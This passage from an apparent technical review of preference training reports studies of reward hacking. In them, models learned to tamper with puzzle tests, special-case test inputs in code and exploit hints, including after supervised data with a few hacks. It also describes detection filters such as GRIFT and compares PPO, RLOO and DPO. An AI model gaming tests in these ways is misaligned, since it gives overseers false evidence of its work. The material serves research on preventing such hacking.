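| Model | Hacking after reinforcement learning alone | Hacking after supervised training, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
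| Qwen2.5-7B | Did not learn to hack | Over 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | Did not learn to hack | Over 96% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Did not learn to hack | Below 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | Did not learn to hack | Below 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Did not learn to hack | Near zero |

The figures above 96% come from the final evaluation. For Qwen2.5-7B, the hacking rate was 96.3% when the model always wrote its most probable next token and 85.0% with ordinary random sampling. Its true success rate dropped as the hacking spread, so hacking was replacing a skill the model already had.

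#### Supervised training planted it, reinforcement learning brought it out

Right after supervised fine-tuning, the models hacked almost none of the puzzles. A developer who tested them then would probably have concluded that the training was safe. But the supervised stage had given the models a tendency to hack, and reinforcement learning turned it into their usual behaviour, often within 100 steps.

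Such a small tendency may matter so much because reinforcement learning can reinforce a hack only after the model has tried it. Five passes over 4,000 puzzles, with eight answers each time, give 160,000 attempts. A model that hacks once in a million attempts has an 85% chance of never hacking during the run, while one that hacks once in a hundred will hack about 1,600 times. When seven honest attempts in a group fail and one hack passes, GRPO reinforces only the hack.

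Supervised training may also have taught the models which hack to use. After both stages, Qwen2.5-7B hacked almost entirely by tampering with the test, which was one of o4-mini's methods. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, changed the puzzle instead. But these are different models, so the supervised stage may not be the cause.

#### More hacks in the data, more hacking later

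In a second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept the supervised dataset at 2,000 answers and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. They tested three models, each with 3 billion parameters. Hacking generally appeared earlier at 10% and 20%, and it always started latest at 5%.

The final rates depended on the model. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% with all three mixtures. With the 5% mixture, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. Both Qwen models ended between 45% and 52% with the two higher shares.

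Llama-3.2-3B's hacking rate had stayed below 20% after training on the original dataset, which contained nearly twice as many hacks as the 5% mixture but also far more honest answers. This suggests that the share of hacks matters more than their number, at least for small models. The honest answers may even have reduced hacking in Qwen2.5-3B, which hacked about 60% of the puzzles after reinforcement learning alone. This is uncertain because the figures come from separate experiments and the mixture test had no version without hacks.

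Removing the hacks gave the strongest evidence that they caused the problem. The researchers removed all of them from the original dataset and repeated both stages with Qwen2.5-7B. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, even though the loophole in the test was still there. The model's true success rate reached about 78%, the highest in any version they tried. The same supervised method therefore either prevented hacking or led to it, depending on about 1% of the data.

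#### Did the hacking spread to other tasks?

Khalifa and colleagues then gave three of the models programming problems from HumanEval, a standard benchmark. They showed each model up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. GPT-5-nano judged whether a solution that passed the visible tests was a hack, for instance because it contained memorised answers to those tests. Its verdicts agreed moderately to substantially with human ones.

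Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks rose from 3% for the original Qwen2.5-7B to 38% after both stages of training, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after supervised fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. On harder problems from LeetCode, the final rates were between 10% and 14%. These hacks differed from those in the puzzle training, so the models seem to have learned something more general than a single trick. The effects of the two stages are harder to separate here than in the puzzle experiment, because there was no HumanEval comparison with models trained only on honest answers.

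### Can a better filter keep the hacks out?

For puzzles, a filter can recompute the answer. Hacks are harder to filter out when the final answer is correct and only the model's method is wrong. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied such hacks by putting the correct answers to maths and programming problems into the prompts as disguised hints. A model could use a hint and still write plausible reasoning that never mentioned it.

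They had a way to label such hacks for evaluation: replace the correct hint with a wrong one and see whether the answer is still right. Developers who don't know about a loophole can't run this test, so the researchers built a filter, GRIFT, that doesn't need it. The filter works on the gradient of the supervised loss, which is the direction in which training on an answer would change the model's weights:

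1. For each answer, compute the gradient for a small set of added weights in five layers of the model.
2. Compress the gradient into a list of 1,024 numbers and scale it to length one. This is the answer's fingerprint.
3. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters.
4. Have an expert read the 16 answers nearest the centre of each cluster and decide which cluster contains the hacks. In the experiments, a strong language model stood in for the expert.
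5. Score every answer by its distance from the two centres, and train only on answers that look honest.

The score is

P(hack) = σ(d_honest − d_hack)

where d_honest and d_hack are the squared distances from the two centres, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. An answer with d_honest = 1.5 and d_hack = 0.5 gets a score of 0.73.

This doesn't contradict the argument about training records, because the gradients only sort the answers into groups, and the expert supplies the outside information about which group is which. With this method, 32 judgements are enough to label thousands of answers, but it depends on hacks being the main difference between the groups. It detected hacks well early in training and badly once more than 90% of the answers were hacks.

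To test the filter, Wang and colleagues started reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-3B, using the prompts with hints, and stopped before hacking took over. They sampled new answers from that checkpoint and kept the ones with correct final answers. From these they chose a subset for supervised fine-tuning, either at random, with GRIFT, or with TRACE, an earlier detector that cuts a model's reasoning short to see how soon it can give the right answer. True accuracy in the table counts only answers that passed the test with a wrong hint.

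| Training | Maths: true accuracy | Maths: accuracy with hints | Code: true accuracy | Code: accuracy with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning checkpoint | 30.5% | 42.0% | 19.6% | 49.5% |
| Supervised, random selection | 32.0% | 45.8% | 15.9% | 54.6% |
| Supervised, TRACE | 35.0% | 47.1% | 15.4% | 67.2% |
| Supervised, GRIFT | 37.1% | 45.7% | 23.3% | 32.8% |

When the code training data was selected at random or with TRACE, supervised training lowered the model's true accuracy but raised its accuracy with hints, as one would expect if the model was learning to rely more on the hints. With GRIFT, the model relied on them much less. On maths, all three selection methods improved true accuracy, and GRIFT improved it most. Of the maths answers GRIFT selected, 88% passed the test with a wrong hint, compared with 71% for TRACE, so even GRIFT let a fair number of hacks through.

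The gains in true accuracy are fairly small. The maths test had 440 problems and the code test 271, so each true-accuracy figure has a standard error of about 2.2 to 2.6 percentage points. The large changes in accuracy with hints on code are much harder to explain by chance.

The paper also reports a far more dramatic result, a fall in true accuracy on maths from 48.4% to 5.7%. This compares two models trained with reinforcement learning, one on prompts without hints and one on prompts with them. It measures the damage hacking does when nobody intervenes, and isn't evidence about supervised fine-tuning.

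In a third task, Wang and colleagues used multiple-choice logic questions, which a model can answer correctly despite faulty reasoning. Accuracy was 45.6% at the checkpoint, 48.3% after supervised training on a random selection of correct answers, and 53.5% with GRIFT. Lucky guesses had diluted the training data, much as lucky ratings do in feedback conditioning.

### Hacking after training on honest answers

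Removing every hack protected Qwen2.5-7B on the puzzles, but it isn't always enough. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) fine-tuned a model on answers that contained no hacks and found that it hacked more than before.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems along with some tests, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, the model had to write code that treated one particular input as a special case. A system prompt pushed the model to pass the tests even this way, and it hacked 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem and kept only honest ones. A language model graded the answers, and the researchers found two or three hacks it had missed when they checked its grades by hand. After this filtering, 146 examples remained.

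They then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the problems and honest answers. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than the original. When they kept the system prompt in the training data, hacking fell, as one would expect from training on honest answers.

#### The reasoning carried the tendency

The training data included the model's reasoning as well as its code. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. Azarbal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to think about passing the tests without being asked, and that this led it to hack.

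An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that with the special prompt, the model considers a hack in 56% of its answers and carries it out in half of those, which gives the 28% hacking rate. After the answers with hacks are removed, 39% of the remaining answers still contain reasoning that considers one. Suppose also that without the special prompt, the original model considers a hack only 10% of the time and again acts on half, so it hacks 5% of the time. Training on the filtered answers raises the share of answers that consider a hack from 10% to 39%. Even if training also teaches the model to act on only a fifth of these ideas, the hacking rate rises from 5% to 7.8%.

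With the same numbers, training would reduce hacking in a model that hacked often to begin with. If the model considered a hack 90% of the time and acted on half of those hacks, its hacking rate would fall from 45% to 7.8%. Azarbal and colleagues found this pattern when they trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Hacking increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates. In every model, removing the system prompt led to more hacking than leaving it in.

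That comparison also helps to rule out another explanation, subliminal learning, in which a model passes on traits to a copy of itself through data that seem unrelated to those traits. The researchers expected an effect caused by subliminal learning to disappear when the student was a different model. The effect persisted, but it was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, so subliminal learning may have added to it.

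The most useful test not yet run is to train on the code without the reasoning. One reader guessed that most of the increase would vanish, and the researchers agreed that the test would be valuable. They had confirmed the effect only in this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they say it is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. The effect matters for anyone who collects answers under one prompt and trains on them under another, because a filter that grades only final answers does not check the reasoning.

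### From harmless hacks to other misbehaviour

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) deliberately put hacks into the training data. Their main claim is that "hacking harmless tasks generalizes to misaligned behavior". Khalifa and colleagues point out that most of the demonstrations in this dataset were deliberately chosen hacks, whereas hacks made up only 1.2% of the puzzle answers and got there by accident. The study is therefore better evidence about what a model might learn from a dataset full of hacks than about the effect of a few that slip past a filter.

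Later work supports a link between hacking and wider misbehaviour. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment scores rose clearly around the time a model began to hack, but not in runs where the model never learned to hack. When training prompts presented hacking as acceptable, scores stayed close to those of models that had never hacked. How prompts present hacking during training may therefore affect what else a model learns from it.

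### Does this apply to human feedback?

Most of these experiments used automatic tests with a clear loophole. Human feedback is less all-or-nothing. A person might reward flattery more often than honesty but will still often reward honest answers.

The calculation for repeated filtering applies to both human feedback and automatic tests. Each round multiplies the odds of the bad behaviour by its acceptance rate divided by that of the good behaviour. In the earlier flattery example this factor was 1.8. For hacking an automatic test, it is 2 if the model solves half its programming problems, but 20 if it solves only one in 20. Few human biases are likely to favour bad behaviour that strongly, so hacking should usually spread more slowly under human feedback. It can still take over, as it did in He and colleagues' translation model, whose reward came from human ratings.

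Filtering is also harder with human feedback. Khalifa and colleagues could identify every hack by checking the arithmetic, but no comparable check exists for flattery or padding. They don't claim that their results cover reward models for natural language. Removing suspicious examples did little to reduce the sycophancy that Blank and colleagues studied.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried filtering for faults in reward models trained on human preferences, including biases towards length and towards refusing harmless requests. They estimated a reward function that would explain how RLHF had changed a model, split that function into features, and used known examples of hacking to find the features that hacks relied on. Then they sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the best one that made little use of those features, and fine-tuned the model on the kept answers with the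 ordinary supervised loss.

Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 11.5%. The gap between proxy and gold reward, measured in a separate synthetic test, shrank from 1.86 to 0.71. The best PPO-based version did better on both, with 8.2% and 0.41, but supervised training achieved nearly 80% of those improvements with about half the compute. So supervised training can also remove some of what a faulty reward model has taught. However, the method needs about 100 to 500 examples of the fault, so developers can use it only on faults that someone has noticed.

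None of these studies mixed a few flattering answers into otherwise honest supervised data and then ran RLHF with a reward model that slightly favours flattery. Such an experiment would be the closest human-feedback equivalent of the puzzle experiment, and it would show whether a bias weaker than a broken test can also bring out a tendency learned in supervised training.

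## Is supervised training more stable than reinforcement learning, and do fresh samples matter?

Supervised methods got their reputation for stability from comparisons with PPO. In Mukobi and colleagues' 2023 sweeps, for example, PPO runs often diverged, while SuperHF runs never did. Researchers have since learned to tune PPO better and found simpler reinforcement-learning algorithms, so comparisons with PPO from 2023 are out of date.

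A comparison of PPO with DPO also varies both the loss and the data. PPO trains on answers the policy has just generated, whereas DPO trains on a fixed dataset. Experiments that separate the effects of the loss and the data suggest that fresh answers account for much of the difference in quality.

### Where PPO's instability comes from

The reward model gives one score to a whole answer, but PPO adjusts the policy token by token. To estimate how much each token contributed to the score, PPO trains a value network to predict the final reward from a partial answer.

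Suppose the value network predicts a reward of 0.5 halfway through a summary and 0.7 after the next token, but the finished summary scores only 0.2. If PPO uses only the predictions, the token's credit is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the token becomes more probable. If PPO uses the final score, the credit is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the token becomes less probable. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, blends the two. A low λ reduces random noise in the credit but makes it more sensitive to the value network's mistakes.

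In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-7B with λ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell with each reduction in λ. They argue that PPO was designed to handle very noisy rewards, a problem that RLHF mostly doesn't have. A policy that learns a game from scratch gets noisy rewards because it acts almost at random. A language model has already learned which few tokens are plausible at each point.

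PPO's training data also keeps changing because the policy writes it, so one bad update makes the next batch worse, and training on that batch can do further damage. To limit each update, PPO divides each token's current probability by its probability when the policy wrote the answer, and ignores any gain from moving this ratio too far from 1. Ahmadian and colleagues found that this clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time, and PPO did slightly better without it. But large changes can still build up over a run. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) occasionally saw PPO collapse completely when they made more than one pass through the prompts, though they could run DPO for three passes over its data. Supervised training on a policy's own samples carries a similar risk, since praise for concision made the feedback-conditional policy's loss unstable.

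PPO is also sensitive to its settings, and a poor choice can leave the model worse than before. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, started with a basic version of PPO that used 64 answers per batch and added three changes one after another:

- They rescaled the credit within each batch to a standard size.
- They used larger batches.
- They let the reference policy slowly follow the policy in training.

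The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on conversations, scored by a separate reward model, and for CodeLlama-34B on two sets of programming problems. The programming columns give the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 5 or 1,000 attempts.

| Training | Conversations (reward) | APPS, introductory (5 attempts) | CodeContests (1,000 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
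| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| + rescaled credit | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

On conversations, the basic version of PPO worked almost as well as the full one. On the introductory programming problems, the basic version cut the success rate by more than half, but with the three changes, PPO increased it. A researcher who tested only the basic version on code would have concluded that PPO doesn't work.

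The moving reference improved these scores, but it also weakens the KL penalty as a safeguard, because the penalty no longer measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The programming rewards came from running tests, but with a learned reward model, the policy could drift much further into answers that the reward model scores inaccurately.

### Simpler reinforcement learning

Ahmadian and colleagues went back to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. It treats the whole answer as one action, so it doesn't need a value network. The update direction is the policy gradient with a baseline subtracted from the reward, which is the average of

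(R(x, y) − b) · ∇log π(y|x), with y sampled from π

where R is the reward after the KL deduction and b is the baseline, such as the average reward so far. Without a baseline, a run in which every reward happened to be positive would push up every answer the policy wrote, good or bad. Subtracting b means that only better-than-usual answers gain. It doesn't change the average direction, because the average of ∇log π(y|x) over the policy's own answers is the gradient of the total probability. The total is always 1, so that gradient is zero.

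A variant called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples k answers to each prompt and uses the average reward of the other k − 1 as the baseline for each. With rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the best answer gets a credit of 2 − 2/3 = 1.33, the worst gets −1.33 and the middle two get zero. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group instead, which gives the same credits up to a factor of k/(k − 1), and then divides them by the spread of the rewards. Both algorithms use a few extra samples instead of a value network.

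The next table gives win rates on held-out prompts. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against reference summaries, and their replies in conversations against the preferred replies in Anthropic's dataset. RAFT is the reward-ranked fine-tuning method of Dong and colleagues.

| Training | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Conversations, Pythia 6.9B | Conversations, LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
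| RAFT, 4 samples | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| REINFORCE with average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

RLOO with four samples beat PPO by 10 to 32 points and needed one fewer network. PPO seems to have gone badly wrong on LLaMA, since its replies averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 104.4 for DPO. The last column is therefore better evidence of how easily PPO fails than of how well it can perform. DPO came close to RLOO in that column without training on any fresh samples. With about 1,000 test prompts, differences of one or two points could easily be noise.

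Ahmadian and colleagues also tested Dong and colleagues' suggestion that ranking protects RAFT from noisy rewards. When they added random noise to the scores, RAFT's true reward dropped more than RLOO's, because noise can change which answer ranks first.

They did not study over-optimisation, so the results show only that reinforcement learning can be simpler and more reliable. An algorithm that raises the reward more reliably may also exploit the reward model's faults more reliably. Dr.GRPO, which also scores answers against their group, lost nearly all its gains in Ono and colleagues' 2026 experiment.

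### DPO against well-tuned PPO

Xu and colleagues tuned PPO and then compared it with DPO. In one experiment, they trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. To put safety first, they preferred the more helpful answer only when both answers were safe. They also tried iterative DPO. In each round, the policy generates new answers, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs. The helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, a model that the dataset's developers released.

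| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| General supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| General SFT, then DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| General SFT, then PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| SFT on safe answers, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| SFT on safe answers, then PPO | 99.6% | +4.47 |
| Iterative DPO, one round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |

DPO did badly when the policy's usual answers differed from those in the dataset. Extra supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers narrowed the difference and raised safety by 16 points. Fresh samples made DPO as safe as PPO, but DPO's answers were still much less helpful than PPO's.

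The results on code look far worse for DPO. On CodeContests, supervised fine-tuning alone solved 15.2% of the test problems when the model could submit ten programs for each. PPO raised this to 22.4%. After DPO, the model solved none of them and often wrote meaningless fragments. DPO had trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, while PPO had trained on the model's own programs and their test results. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the loss or the data caused DPO's failure.

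On APPS, Xu and colleagues used DPO with programs the model had written and nearly perfect labels from the tests. When all five of the model's attempts at a problem failed, they used a correct program from the dataset as the chosen answer. This would have happened most often on the hardest problems, where those programs probably differed most from anything the model would write. The 34-billion-parameter model's score on introductory problems still fell from 38.6% to 34.2%, but because some programs came from the dataset, this doesn't show how DPO would perform with only the model's own samples.

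Xu and colleagues put much more effort into improving PPO than DPO, and PPO didn't always help either. On APPS, it slightly lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score. In conversations judged by GPT-4, PPO's answers beat DPO's by 42 to 30, with 28 ties.

Ivison and colleagues found a smaller advantage for PPO in a broader test. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, with DPO and with PPO on each of five preference datasets. Both methods started from the same model and used the same labels. PPO's average score across 11 benchmarks was higher than DPO's for all five datasets, by a mean of 0.7 points. The choice of dataset made a much larger difference, with DPO's average ranging from 54.7 to 61.0.

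PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. It also scored 2.3 points higher on safety, but this came entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where volunteers had often preferred toxic answers. With that dataset, safety fell from 91.8 to 79.4 under PPO and to 67.3 under DPO. On the other four datasets, PPO was slightly less safe than DPO on average.

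PPO's results could still change abruptly. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters averaged 65.8 after PPO and 64.1 after DPO. When Ivison and colleagues replaced some of PPO's training prompts with maths and coding prompts, and changed nothing else, the model's average after PPO dropped to 58.9, below its score of 61.3 before any preference training.

### The same loss with fresh answers

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) kept the loss the same and changed only the source of the answers. They used IPO, which pulls the margin between two answers towards a fixed target. The offline version trained on a fixed set of preference pairs. In the online version, the policy generated two new answers at each step, and a separate preference model chose the better one. That model was trained on the same pairs as the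 offline policy, so the online version had no extra human feedback.

Tang and colleagues ran the experiment on four datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The policies and preference models had 770 million parameters, and an 11-billion-parameter gold model labelled the original pairs and judged the final answers. On all four datasets, both the online and offline versions improved and then got worse as they moved away from the starting policy. The online version reached a higher peak and was generally better at the same KL divergence. Poor tuning of the offline version is unlikely to explain the online version's advantage, because the researchers tried many settings for the offline version and only one for the online version.

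They then tested five explanations for the gap.

#### More varied answers

The online policy may have benefited from the variety of seeing answers from every stage of its training. Tang and colleagues saved all of those answers and their labels, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. The new policy did little better than the ordinary offline one, except on the chat dataset, where it nearly matched the online policy. Training on the same data in its original order necessarily reproduced the online run, so the order mattered a great deal. Shuffling the data slightly did no harm, which suggests that answers can be slightly out of date.

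#### Better answers

To test whether the original pairs were too poor, Tang and colleagues took new pairs from the finished online policy, which was very good, and had the gold model label them. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting policy only slightly. A comparison of two excellent answers is not much use to a policy that would rarely produce either. Pairs helped more when at least one answer came from the starting policy.

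#### More accurate judgement

A preference model is usually better at picking the preferred answer than a policy of the same size. But greater accuracy didn't make a policy write better answers. The offline policies picked the preferred answer in 60–70% of the dataset's pairs and the online policies in less than 50%, yet the online policies wrote better answers.

#### A different loss

Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with ordinary supervised training on the better answer of each pair. The online version still did better, again except on the chat dataset, but shuffled online data now worked about as well as fresh data. Imitation therefore seems to need only the right answers in the data, while a loss that compares two answers also needs them to appear at the right point in training.

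#### Larger policies

The gap narrowed slowly with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters but didn't close. All of these T5 models are small and old by current standards, and it is unknown whether the gap would close in much larger models.

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that fresh samples, and losses that make bad answers less likely, matter most when the best answers are far from what the starting model usually writes, according to Ivison and colleagues. Tang and colleagues report that it found no clear gain when the highest-reward answers already lay within the offline data. This could explain why DPO did so well on conversations with LLaMA-7B and so badly on competitive programming.

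In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on maths problems and open-ended instructions, using GRPO and several versions of DPO. DPO with fresh samples performed about as well as GRPO, even when the samples were refreshed only periodically, and both clearly beat DPO on fixed data. On those tasks at least, the choice of loss mattered much less than whether the samples were fresh.

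### How much of the answer space must the data cover?

Theory offers one reason why fixed data can fail. Let μ(y|x) be the probability of finding answer y to prompt x in the preference data. The coverage coefficient of a policy π is the largest value of

π(y|x) / μ(y|x)

over all prompts and answers. If a policy gives an answer half the time and that answer makes up a tenth of the data, the ratio for it is 5. If the policy ever gives an answer that couldn't appear in the data, the ratio is infinite. The data have *global* coverage if the coefficient stays below some finite limit for every possible policy, and *partial* coverage if it does so for every policy within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

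Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that offline contrastive methods such as DPO need global coverage to be sure of finding the best policy, while partial coverage is enough for online RLHF.

The formula for the best RLHF policy shows where the difference comes from. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, then Z(x) is at least 1, and

π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x) ≤ exp(1/β)

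With β = 0.1, the best policy can make an answer at most e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable as it is under the reference policy, so it stays within 10 nats of that policy. If the reference policy writes a certain kind of nonsense once in a billion answers, the best policy writes it at most about once in 45,000, even if the reward model gives it a perfect score. This limit holds whether or not the data include such nonsense. DPO's loss sets no such limit on unrated answers, because their implicit rewards are limited only by how probable the answers can become.

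The limit does not protect against faults that the reference policy already shows fairly often. If a fault appears in one answer in a thousand, an increase of up to 22,000 times is more than enough for it to appear in every answer.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with eight prompts and eight possible answers to each. For one answer that was not in the data, DPO raised the probability from 11% to 23%. The reward model also overrated some missing answers, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low. PPO can apply this penalty because it samples answers and measures how far their probabilities have drifted.

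No real dataset has global coverage of everything a language model could write, so the theorem implies only that DPO has no guarantee. Coverage also doesn't fully explain Tang and colleagues' results, because the shuffled data contained the same answers as the online run and still worked badly. Their experiment measured what a policy learned in a limited number of steps, whereas the theorem concerns the solution a method would eventually find.

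### Why would fresh samples help without new labels?

It may seem odd that the online policy could do better using the same human labels. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the labels it learned from, and that answers sampled from the policy can't add any.

Their preferred explanation is that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. In the number puzzles from the previous section, checking that 3 × 7 + 5 makes 26 takes simple arithmetic, but finding that solution takes a search. A reward model that learns the simple rule for checking can guide reinforcement learning towards a policy that finds solutions. DPO has to learn this harder skill directly from the preference pairs.

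Simpler rules also take less data to learn. A noiseless label on one pair provides at most one bit of information, so identifying one of 1,000 possible graders takes at least 10 labels, while identifying one of a billion possible policies takes at least 30. If each grader has one best policy, the labels that identify the grader also determine the policy, and reinforcement learning can find it with more computation instead of more labels. On this account, the advantage should shrink when judging is about as hard as writing.

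Tang and colleagues found that preference models judge answers better than policies do, which fits the first step of the argument. The comparison isn't a clean test, because their preference models take both answers as input together, while a policy has to score each one separately.

Preferring simple graders reduces the number of labels needed, but it can also lead to reward hacking because a simple grader can be wrong. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, for example, reward models relied on length.

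### Fresh samples bring back the grader

A person or a model has to judge the new answers. Tang and colleagues' online runs used 4,000 steps with 32 prompts each, or 128,000 comparisons, more than the 92,000 human comparisons in the Reddit summarisation dataset. A developer would need a new set for every run. In practice, a model does most of the grading, so DPO with fresh samples depends on a learned grader, as PPO does.

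In the same experiments, the preference model agreed less with the gold model as training moved the policy away from the original data. Tang and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why the online policy over-optimised. Fresh samples therefore reduce the problem of unrated answers, but they expose the policy to the preference model's mistakes about new answers.

Ivison and colleagues saw signs of this when they ran PPO for longer than usual. Scores kept improving on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, but fell on grade-school maths and on following instructions that a program can check.

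A better reward model improved PPO training only slightly. When used to pick the best of 16 answers, a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised the benchmark average by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for a 13-billion-parameter one. But using the larger model instead of the smaller one for PPO training raised the overall average from 62.2 to just 62.8, mostly because of better maths.

### Does cautious DPO make later hacking worse?

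Developers often run DPO first and reinforcement learning afterwards. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) claims that a large β in the DPO stage makes later reward hacking more likely. Its evidence is weak, and one might expect the opposite, because a large β keeps the policy close to its starting point.

They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of β, then used reinforcement learning on grade-school maths problems. The proxy reward was the average score from three smaller reward models, and the true measure was the share of correct answers. They divided each by its starting value and subtracted the true measure from the proxy. They measured hacking by adding up this gap over the run, counting only the periods when it was positive. The totals were 31.1 for β = 0.310, 43.0 for β = 1.000 and 145.8 for β = 2.379.

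Three totals in increasing order are weak evidence, because they would come out in this order one time in six even if β had no effect. The paper's claim of statistical significance (p < 0.05) therefore can't be right. Sahoo and colleagues report no results from repeated runs, although they recommend that anyone reproducing the work use at least three random seeds.

The measure is also unreliable. A reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero, so dividing by the starting reward can give almost any result. A one-point rise counts as a tenfold gain if the reward starts at 0.1, but as a 10% gain if it starts at 10. In the run with the smallest β, the gap reached about −3 million at one point. A starting accuracy of zero could explain this, because the formula would then divide later accuracies by about 0.0000001.

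The gap was also negative for most of the training, meaning that accuracy rose more from its starting value than the proxy reward did. This is the reverse of reward hacking, but Sahoo and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the proxy overestimates performance.

Even a reliable difference between the runs might not have come from DPO, because β also set the penalty for drift during reinforcement learning. The second stage therefore differed between the runs too.

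Their proposed mechanism doesn't fit the measurements either. They argue that a large β makes the policy's answers less varied, which takes them into regions where the reward models are unreliable. But before reinforcement learning began, the three policies had almost the same entropy (a measure of variety), at 0.81 to 0.82. The most cautious policy became slightly more varied during reinforcement learning, and its answers were the closest to the reward models' training data. The proof in the appendix shows that entropy rises with β, although it is meant to prove that entropy falls.

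Cautious DPO might still make later hacking worse, but testing this would require repeated runs, more values of β and the same reinforcement-learning settings throughout. In Khalifa and colleagues' puzzle experiment, removing the hacks from the supervised data prevented later hacking, which is much better evidence that a supervised stage can matter.

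## Which repairs reduce over-optimisation in supervised methods?

The simplest repairs are to raise β or stop training sooner. More elaborate repairs change the loss to make the outcome less sensitive to those two settings. Most of these guard against problems caused by answers that the data barely cover, but do little about labels that reward the wrong thing.

### A larger β and an earlier stop

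In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 1B on the Reddit summaries with DPO and with their own method, χPO (chi-squared preference optimisation). GPT-4o compared each final model's summaries with a baseline. The table gives average win rates over three random seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
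| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

After one training pass, raising β from 0.005 to 0.05 increased DPO's win rate by 41 points. At the larger β, stopping after one pass instead of four increased the win rate by nearly 18 points. With the larger β and a single pass, DPO did about as well as the best χPO model, since the remaining gap of 0.7 points is well within the noise.

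A larger β also limits how much the policy can improve. Suppose the reference policy writes an excellent answer once in a thousand attempts, and that answer's reward is one point higher than every other answer's. The optimal policy writes the excellent answer 96% of the time with β = 0.1, but only 0.27% of the time with β = 1.

Early stopping has a different drawback: developers need an outside judge to compare answers from several checkpoints, because the training loss doesn't show when quality peaks. If two checkpoints have true win rates five points apart, developers need about 800 judged answers from each for the gap to be twice its standard error.

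No single point to stop training may suit every preference pair. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch and colleagues analyse DPO on a simplified language model that ignores word order, and find that the chosen answer's probability falls fastest when the two answers are similar. Stopping early enough to protect those pairs leaves the policy undertrained on pairs whose answers differ more.

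### A penalty that grows with the ratio

χPO makes it expensive for an answer to become far more likely than it was under the reference policy. Let z be the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). DPO's implicit reward is β·log z, and χPO's is β·(z + log z). The loss is otherwise the same:

m = β·(z_chosen + log z_chosen) − β·(z_rejected + log z_rejected)

loss = −log σ(m)

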